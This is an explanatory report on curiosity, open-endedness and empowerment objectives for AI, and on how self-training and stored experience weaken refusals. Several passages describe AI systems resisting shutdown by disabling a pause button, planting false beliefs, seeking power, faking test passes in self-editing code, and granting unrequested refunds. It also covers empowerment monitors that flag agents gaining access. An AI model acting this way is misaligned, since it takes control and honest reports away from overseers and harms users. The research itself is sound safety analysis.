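Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than people. According to a later Fortune report, he planned to train xAI's models to be "maximally curious" and to seek the truth. He contrasted this with programming morality into an AI, according to Dezeen, which relayed a Reuters report.

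There is some sense in the idea. An agent that is still learning from people loses that opportunity if they die out, and a city does offer more to learn than a bare moon. But Musk's reported remarks don't specify a reward, and none of the three formulas leads reliably to his conclusion:

- With prediction error, people have to compete with noise. A cheap hardware random number generator produces millions of unpredictable bits a second.
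- With novelty, the agent would want people in situations that have never occurred before, which could include new kinds of war and disaster.
- With learning progress, people would matter less as the agent came to understand them. It might also learn fastest by experimenting on them.

An AI could also find people interesting without treating them well, just as a biologist can find mice fascinating and still dissect them. Curiosity could give an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep everyone alive or to leave people free.

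The comparison with planets is also too favourable to humanity, because a powerful AI would compare humanity with whatever else it could make from the same resources. It might find a growing society of AIs far more interesting than people. Curiosity also would not give it a reason to accept correction, because being switched off would end its exploration.

### Endless novelty that people can learn from

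Research on open-endedness asks for more than curiosity about what already exists. It aims at systems that keep producing new things, as evolution and human technology have done. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this from the point of view of an observer who sees a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's loss in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

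$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb E[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb E[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. Learnability resembles learning progress, and novelty requires that the progress never run out. A fair coin isn't novel because later tosses are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is novel, but it isn't learnable because watching the old channels doesn't help to predict the next one.

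Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs can be open-ended for a student of engineering but not for a mouse, which can't learn the principles. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's AlphaGo as open-ended within the game of Go, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from. Another DeepMind agent, AdA, learnt an expanding range of tasks in a simulated world, but its novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

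Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, since it would have to create knowledge that isn't in its training data. They want people to remain the observers who matter, so a system whose products became too complex for people to learn from would no longer count as open-ended for us. This is a sensible aim, but their definition of open-endedness doesn't require the observers to be human or the products to be beneficial. A series of ever more ingenious weapons that engineers could understand would be both novel and learnable, and so would meet the definition. Hughes and colleagues do warn about dangerous discoveries, and say that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

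Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why open-ended search is hard to direct. They distinguish what the designers want, what the search algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. The reward in ordinary training translates the designers' aim fairly directly, but in open-ended search it is only a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good.

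Ecoffet and colleagues' main example of a gap between a reward and an agent's goals is evolution, which rewards survival and reproduction but produced people who want food and sex, and who use contraception. Most work on AI safety treats such a gap as a failure, but they point out that much of what people value, including justice and art, came from going beyond what evolution rewarded. A search can produce agents whose goals are better or worse than its reward, and tight control might prevent both. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints that work early may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep revising them.

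### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine puts some of these ideas into practice. Its name refers to a theoretical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system works as follows:

1. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code.
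2. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
4. The new agent takes a programming benchmark, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The preference for agents with few descendants acts like a novelty bonus, because it directs the search towards lineages it has explored little. Weak agents also have some chance of being selected, in case one leads to a later breakthrough.

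After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions that always built on the latest agent, or that used the original agent to make every change, did worse. The language model stayed fixed, so all of the improvement came from changes to the program around it, such as better editing tools. A 2026 survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

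Changes count as improvements if they raise the benchmark score, so the system is as open to reward hacking as any other. An edit that made tests appear to pass would raise an agent's score and its chance of being copied, and its descendants would inherit the edit. The design also assumes that an agent that scores higher on programming tests is better at improving itself, which would no longer hold if the agent had learnt to fake passing results. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments under human supervision. They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the code that agents could edit, though they suggest that future work could let the system modify these too.

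## What would an assistant optimise if trained to increase human empowerment?

A curiosity reward depends only on what the agent encounters, so people affect it only as a source of new experience. Empowerment measures how much influence someone's actions have on what happens next. Like curiosity, it can serve as a reward without labels or a stated goal, but researchers can compute it for a person instead of the agent.

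### Influence measured in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single reason why an agent might prefer some situations to others. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Each increases the number of the agent's options.

Simply counting actions would be misleading, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of $n$ actions into it and receives a sensor reading $n$ steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve:

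$$\mathfrak E_n=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n})$$

Suppose a person faces four doors. If each opens onto a different room, the person's empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If two of them open onto the same room, three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If the room is chosen at random regardless of which door the person opens, empowerment is zero.

The formula doesn't account for whether the influence is useful. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' examples, evolution guided by empowerment would remove the eyes of an animal that lives in total darkness. If the animal could produce flashes of light, it would keep both its eyes and this ability, even if the flashes served no purpose.

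The behaviour that an empowerment objective rewards depends heavily on whose actions go into the formula. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has a reason to collect keys, money and passwords, and Ellis and colleagues warn that this would create a general power-seeking agent. If an assistant is instead rewarded for a person's empowerment, it has a reason to unlock doors for that person. The formula then uses the person's actions, while training changes only the assistant.

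### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that tries to infer what a person wants can go wrong if its model of the person is wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoided inferring goals by training assistants to increase human empowerment. Exact empowerment takes too much computation, so they simulated random actions by the person and measured how widely the final states varied. They believed they were the first to use the idea successfully with real people. Their method could not beat an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

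Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, adapted the objective to larger environments. Their effective empowerment depends on how the person actually behaves, not on the best they could do:

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action in state $s_t$, $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. Neural networks estimate how many times more probable the later state becomes once the person's action is known. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of that ratio.

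Myers and colleagues tested this with simulated people. The new method did about as well as *AvE* when the assistant had to move two blocks out of someone's way. With more blocks, *AvE* did worse than an assistant acting at random, and the new method did much better. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, the new method scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the person's reward. Its lead was smaller in the other two kitchens.

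They also proved a link between empowerment and reward. Over a long enough horizon, the person's average reward $\mathcal J$ satisfies

$$\mathcal J\ \ge\ \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal E}$$

where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks better actions. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states. A kitchen on fire then counts as much as a kitchen with dinner ready. The result is also only a lower bound, so an increase in empowerment doesn't guarantee an increase in reward.

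### Empower: write the obvious part, then stop

Ellis and colleagues brought the idea to language models. They had a common complaint about coding assistants in mind, which is that an assistant suggests a long block of code, the programmer accepts it, and then has to repair the part that rested on a wrong guess. Their method, Empower, prepares training examples as follows:

1. It takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point.
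2. A language model reads the program's actual continuation and gives each token a probability. The model doesn't see the problem that the program is meant to solve.
3. Empower keeps the longest stretch whose total surprise stays below a threshold $\eta$:

$$i^*=\max\big\{i:\,-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\big\}$$

4. The assistant learns to write exactly this stretch after the cut, and then to stop.

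In the formula, $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability for the next $i$ tokens. Suppose the threshold is one bit and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3.

| Token | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Total so far (bits) | Probability of the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 86% |
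| 3 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 2.28 | 21% |

The fourth token takes the total past one bit, so the suggestion ends after the third. Ideally, the fourth token is where the programmer has a real decision to make. But small uncertainties also add up. Ten tokens with a probability of 93% each together exceed one bit, so a suggestion would end after the ninth even though none of them involved much of a choice.

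### Results with simulated programmers

The method is meant for code written by people, but the experiments used programs written by Google's language model Gemma-3-27B-it. Gemma wrote one solution to each of 4,138 competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues kept all the solutions, including incorrect ones. In the main test, Gemma also simulated the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and add a few tokens. The table shows the percentage of 554 problems solved.

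| Assistant | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens | Trained on the next 10 tokens | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Empower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The most important comparison is with the assistants trained on fixed lengths, because they learnt from the same programs as Empower and differed only in where they stopped. Empower's success rate was roughly double theirs. The abstract gives an average increase of 192%, but from the figures in this table the increase is 109% over training on 10 tokens and 117% over training on 20.

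With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the programmer, Empower again came first with all three assistants. Its lead over the best alternative was 11 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 2 points, or about one standard error, for Qwen3-8B.

The set-up favours cautious suggestions. The simulated programmer can't change code already in the program, so one bad suggestion can permanently ruin a solution. The tables also don't include results for a programmer working alone. Part of Empower's advantage may therefore come from doing less damage than the other assistants.

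### The study with 18 people

Eighteen real programmers, who could delete code, each worked on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with Empower. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy Empower more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. A smaller majority, 61%, said Empower made more relevant suggestions, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

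| Per participant or suggestion | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher than the other assistant's, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. But Empower made fewer suggestions, so its users accepted about 17 each, compared with about 21 for the other assistant. Its users also deleted fewer characters, but Empower's suggestions were only about half as long, so there was less to delete.

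The study is reasonable evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the other assistant had no training on code completions. Ellis and colleagues don't report how many people solved the problem with each assistant, or how quickly. They used only short exercises, and say ordinary software may require a better estimate of what a programmer will write.

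The experiment wasn't entirely free of human preference data, although nobody compared individual suggestions to create training data. In a pilot study, people tended to prefer Empower with a threshold of 4, so the team used that value instead of the 0.32 from the simulations. The starting models had also already been post-trained, probably with human preferences.

### How far Empower is from empowerment

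Empower is imitation with a stopping rule. It never measures whether the programmer has more influence after accepting a suggestion, and no part of training rewards the assistant for increasing that influence. The connection to the definition is an upper bound on the effective empowerment of writing one token:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\mid\ell_{1:n})\ \le\ H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

Here $\ell^H_{n+1}$ is the token the programmer writes next and $\ell^+$ is the later text. If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so writing it can't give the programmer much influence over the later text, and the assistant may as well write it instead.

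But a choice can be hard to predict without being important. A programmer might be equally likely to call a variable `total` or `result`, which gives the choice one bit of entropy. The name doesn't affect what the program does, but Empower still treats it as a decision worth leaving to the programmer. Even an exact calculation of empowerment would treat it that way, because the name keeps appearing in the later text.

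The training rule also approximates the bound in several ways. It uses a language model in place of the programmer, and the surprise of the token that actually came next in place of the average over all possible tokens. It then adds up this surprise over a whole stretch, although the bound covers a single token. The thresholds also differ a lot. At 0.32 bits, a stretch must be at least 80% likely as a whole, but at 4 bits it need only be about 6% likely. The assistant in the user study would therefore have learnt to continue past the fourth token in the example above.

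An advantage of this distance from the definition is that the assistant can't raise a score by changing the programmer or the environment, because Empower selects its training text before training starts. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise actual empowerment could do this, and the objections below apply to that kind of agent.

### When people's interests conflict

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They built small grid worlds in which an assistant helps a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursues its own goals. The bystander counts as disempowered if its effective empowerment is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. Each row of the table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts.

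| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Neither objective includes the bystander, so the assistant had no reason to harm the bystander or to avoid doing so.

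The percentages count any loss, however small, so a rate near 50% could mean that the assistant harmed the bystander about as often as it helped. The clearest result is the 96% for the goal-inferring assistant that could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment objective did much better there, possibly because its calculation assumed a bystander who moves at random.

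One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. A simple sum also permits large sacrifices, since the assistant can take 2 bits of empowerment from one person if another gains 3.

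### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that limits such trades. They define a person's power by the goals that the person could reach:

$$W_h=\log_2\sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

$V_h(g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ if they wanted to, and $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. With $\zeta=2$, two goals the person is certain to reach are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits. The assistant never guesses which goal the person has.

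Leaving aside an exponent that evens out power over time, the assistant's reward at any moment is

$$U=-\sum_h 2^{-W_h}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1 bit of power, so that $U=-1$. If the assistant takes away Ana's last choice and gives Ben 20 bits, about a million options, the reward falls to −1.000001. The trade therefore isn't worth making, even though it would raise the sum of their power from 2 bits to 20.

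Under this formula, no single person's gain can outweigh the loss of Ana's last choice, but moderate gains by several people can. If Carl also starts with 1 bit, the reward is −1.5. Taking away Ana's last choice while raising Ben and Carl to 3 bits each increases the reward to −1.25.

Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a grid world with one robot and one person. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because the test involved only one person, it couldn't check the protection against unfair trades. The claims about larger groups come from the formulas and very simple cases. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for failures.

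### People who want fewer options

Many good decisions reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Getting married, making a promise and asking to be banned from a casino also reduce a person's options. An assistant shouldn't discourage such decisions for that reason. People also care about how good their options are. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

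Heitzig and Potham's objective does limit the number of options in one respect. People make more mistakes when there is more to choose from, so the best number of options is about

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

where $\beta_h$ describes how reliably the person chooses. With $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$, the assistant would offer about 19. This protects people from a confusing menu. It doesn't respect a wish to give up an option that they could handle perfectly well.

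The same reasoning can make the assistant paternalistic. An assistant trained to increase a person's future power will provide something dangerous only if it predicts that the person will use it safely. That may be sensible with a weapon, but the assistant would apply the same test to a risky sport or an unconventional career.

### Changing the person or the person's beliefs

Effective empowerment depends on the person's behaviour, so an assistant can also increase it by changing that behaviour. Someone who always takes the first of four doors, because it leads home, has an effective empowerment of zero. If the assistant persuades them to pick doors at random, it rises to 2 bits, although they now get home only a quarter of the time. Channel capacity is 2 bits in both cases, so it avoids this particular problem.

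An assistant trained on Heitzig and Potham's measure might give people false beliefs about what others will do, if those beliefs would help them coordinate and reach more of their goals. Penalising the assistant for differences between people's beliefs and its own predictions could discourage this. But the penalty would work only as well as those predictions, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world.

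### Power held on other people's behalf

An assistant may be able to help people more if it first gains money, knowledge or access for itself. The objective does not penalise this as long as people also end up with more power. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that does research and shares all its findings. Everyone gains power, but the AI gains the most because only it can understand some of the findings.

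Their analysis of off-switches is more worrying. An AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons would usually disable only the destroy button, because it could no longer help anyone after being destroyed. If it considered itself very useful, it might disable the pause button as well. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since the AI would do it only when doing so increased total human power. But the AI would be relying on its own estimate of its usefulness, and people most need an off-switch when that estimate is wrong.

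One proposed precaution is to make the AI assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random or even against people's power, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it. The objective also limits how hard the AI optimises, in case the measure leaves out something important. Neither precaution has been tested yet. Myers and colleagues warn of a simpler danger, that anyone who controls such an AI could reverse the sign of the reward and use the system to weaken political opponents.

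### Measuring how much power an agent has

Developers of an assistant that might gather power need a way to detect it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measure an agent's own effective empowerment from records of its observations and actions, without needing goals or scores. They adapted Myers and colleagues' estimation method to text, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same state.

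Their main question was whether empowerment could indicate general ability. In three of the four parts of WebArena, a test of using websites, agents with higher empowerment also earned higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. Across all of WebArena, the correlation was only 0.39. The exceptions are informative:

- On shopping tasks, there was no clear relationship. Agents could move around the site well enough, and their difficulty may have been in reasoning about prices.
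- On Reddit tasks, a Qwen model had high empowerment but performed poorly. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test site for the real internet, where there was more to do but nothing that helped with the task.
- On retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service, smaller models scored higher than larger ones. They invented invalid commands, and the varied error messages looked like influence. All the models failed at least 93% of these tasks.

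The measure therefore detects influence whether or not it serves the task. This makes it less reliable as a test of ability but potentially useful for monitoring. Song and colleagues changed one website so that agents needed to find a username and password to use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so individual values contain some error, but the difference was statistically clear.

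A monitor could use such jumps to flag moments when an agent gains access, without needing a list of forbidden actions. It would also flag logins that the task requires, so someone would still have to decide which gains are legitimate. Song and colleagues add that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it could miss an agent that gains power by persuasion.

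## Does safe behaviour survive training without human feedback?

Developers usually use post-training to teach an assistant to refuse harmful requests. Most of the rewards in this report score mathematics, code or puzzles, and do not depend on whether the model refuses such requests. Training with them could therefore weaken the model's existing caution as a side effect. One exception is the Claude assistant trained on self-labelled comparisons. Its labels also covered harmlessness, and it did better on safety than the version trained on human labels.

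### Safety scores before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that other teams had trained on tasks the models made themselves. Four came from Absolute Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests before and after this training, or the percentage of requests refused for RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious programs.

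| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. The smallest drop, 2.7 points on HEx-PHI, is only eight of 300 answers and could be due to chance. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, and all four models lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points on it.

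Shao, Ren and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models, measuring safety on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. They inspected the tasks that the 7-billion-parameter Coder model had trained on and found ordinary programming exercises and nothing harmful.

### Lost caution or added skill?

All four starting models were base models with no safety training. Their refusals probably came from imitating text in which an assistant refuses, although Shao, Ren and colleagues describe these results as a decline in safety alignment.

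The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether a model refused a harmful request or tried to carry it out and failed. HEx-PHI counts an answer as safe unless the judge gives it the worst of five scores, which is for fully carrying out the request. A rambling or unfinished answer therefore counts as safe. Absolute Zero teaches models to finish their answers, so some of the drop may come from models completing harmful requests that they previously tried and failed to complete.

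RedCode-Gen is more informative here because it counts only clear refusals. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model refused about 50 of 160 requests before the training and one after it, a drop that greater skill can't explain. Training on exercises that never called for a refusal seems to have removed the model's tendency to refuse.

Two other systems started from models that had already been post-trained. AgentGen, built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, became less safe on a test of AI agents after training on planning tasks in generated environments. SEAgent, which operates a computer, trained on tasks that grew harder as its abilities improved. Before this training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but afterwards it complied.

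SEAgent's rate of unsafe behaviour on phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal information, also rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Shao, Ren and colleagues say that it completely lost its awareness of phishing, but this overstates the result, since it still avoided the unsafe outcome in more than a quarter of cases. The sample was also small, as the whole test had 140 tasks in ten categories. The two percentages don't fit the same number of phishing tasks, so some attempts may be missing from the scores.

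Across all categories, unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. SEAgent had also become much better at harmless computer tasks, with its success rate in one word processor rising from 4.4% to 31.8%. An agent that can finish more tasks will finish more harmful ones even if it is no more willing to attempt them, so the refusal that disappeared is better evidence of lost caution than the rise in the overall rate.

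### One alarming reasoning trace

Absolute Zero reports a more dramatic warning sign. While setting a task, the paper's Llama-3.1-8B model wrote that its aim was to outsmart both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment".

The model was acting as the proposer, which gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, so the aim of outsmarting the solver is close to its actual task. The contempt for humans is not part of that task, but the human writing the model was trained on includes plenty of fiction in which machines talk like this.

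One trace shows that such a sentence can occur, but not how often, whether training made it more common, or whether the model would act on it. To answer these questions, researchers would have to compare many traces from before and after training, and from a model trained the same way on human-written tasks. The safety tests of Absolute Zero covered only Qwen models, so they don't help interpret this trace.

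### Does self-agreement weaken refusals?

The evidence on majority-vote training is mixed. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to five small assistants from the Qwen and Llama families. Post-training had already taught these models to refuse harmful requests, so TTRL could weaken that behaviour. The team measured how often the models gave harmful answers to three sets of requests designed to get past refusals.

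Training on mathematics questions alone changed the rate of harmful answers by three percentage points or less in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In the other two, the rate fell by more, in one case from 35% to 5%.

Results were worse when the training questions also included ordinary, harmless requests, with harmful answers becoming more common in all three models for which results are shown. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the vote rewarded the models for following instructions, and that the models then also followed instructions they should have refused. This explanation is plausible, but a run with random rewards would be needed to show that the vote was responsible.

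When the training questions included harmful requests instead, refusals usually became more common. Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whatever a model already does. One result contradicts this, because the smallest Qwen model gave harmful answers to 74% of one set of questions before training and to none afterwards.

The way TTRL counts votes may explain the exception. It compares only the end of each answer, and refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 16 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending and the other 48 all end differently, the refusals get the most votes. The effect is fortunate here, but it depends on how refusals are worded, not on whether refusing is right. It also had a drawback, since all five models improved less in mathematics than they did when trained on mathematics questions alone.

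### Is the missing human feedback to blame?

Ordinary fine-tuning can erode refusals too. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that training a safe assistant on harmless examples could make it less safe. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) say in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this also happens with further human preference training. A drop in safety after self-training therefore doesn't show that the lack of human feedback caused it.

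As a control, Shao, Ren and colleagues collected the harmless problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder had solved correctly during self-play and used ordinary fine-tuning to train the original model to imitate the solutions. Safety fell from 70.5% to 52.25% after this fine-tuning, but only to 63.5% after Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning. The control compares two ways of learning from self-made tasks and doesn't test human-written ones.

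Cho and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems with checkable answers with models trained to imitate worked solutions. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 24.8 points. They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without making a model less safe.

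The results differ between starting models, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 requests from BeaverTails, the largest of the five test sets.

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
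| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

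The improvement came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that started with a very high rate of harmful answers. All three assistants trained by reinforcement learning became slightly worse on this test. The largest assistant's rate of harmful answers rose by 5.8 points, which is too much to attribute to chance but far less than the rise after imitation. Other teams built the two imitation models with their own data, so the training method isn't the only difference.

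None of these studies trained the same assistant by the same reinforcement learning on self-set and on human-written tasks and then compared its refusals. The closest figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, where harmful answers rose by 2.1 points after training on human-written mathematics, and safe answers on HarmBench fell by 4.5 points after Absolute Zero, which uses self-set tasks. Self-set tasks might do somewhat more harm, but the two tests used different requests, and both changes are small enough to be partly chance.

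Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect little change. Let $s$ be the probability that an answer is safe and $g$ its expected reward. The closed-form optimum from the first section then gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(s,\,e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb E\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

where the averages on the right are over the starting model's answers. If safe and unsafe answers to a request earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time. A reward that ignores the request leaves this at 60%. A reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing would reduce it to 36% with $\beta=1$.

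The formula treats each prompt separately, as the theorem about majority votes did. In practice, training on one kind of prompt can also change a model's answers to another kind. This must be why refusals dropped after training on harmless programming exercises.

### Agents that learn from stored experience

An agent's caution can also weaken without any training. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save lessons from past tasks and add the most relevant ones to later prompts, leaving the language model unchanged. Seven models collected lessons only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful tasks.

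All seven became less safe on all three tests. On BrowserART, a test of agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. The rises were smaller on Agent-SafetyBench, between 1.8 and 6.7 points.

Longer prompts alone can change a model's behaviour, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the lessons with general instructions of the same length. In a second set of runs, where the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, GPT-4o reached 51% on BrowserART with the lessons and 38% with the general instructions, so the content of the lessons mattered. Nearly all of that content was about how to complete a task, and retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe.

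Some of this again came from added skill. The team examined household tests in which a lesson had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the result changed because the lesson had corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously failed for a technical reason and could now carry out the harmful task.

Shao, Ren and colleagues found a larger effect with Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the model collected strategies from 50 software repair problems, its refusal rate for malicious programs fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another test, a customer-service agent gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and then offered refunds that nobody had requested. Clearing the memory should undo such changes, but it can't undo changes that training has made to a model's parameters.

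### How well do repairs work?

The most direct fix is to add safety training afterwards. Shao, Ren and colleagues used DPO to train the Absolute Zero version of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset. For agents with a memory, they changed only the prompt, telling the agent to treat past experience as a reference and make its own decision.

| Measure | Original | After self-training or added memory | After the repair |
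|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on HarmBench, with DPO | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Malicious programs refused, with the new prompt | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
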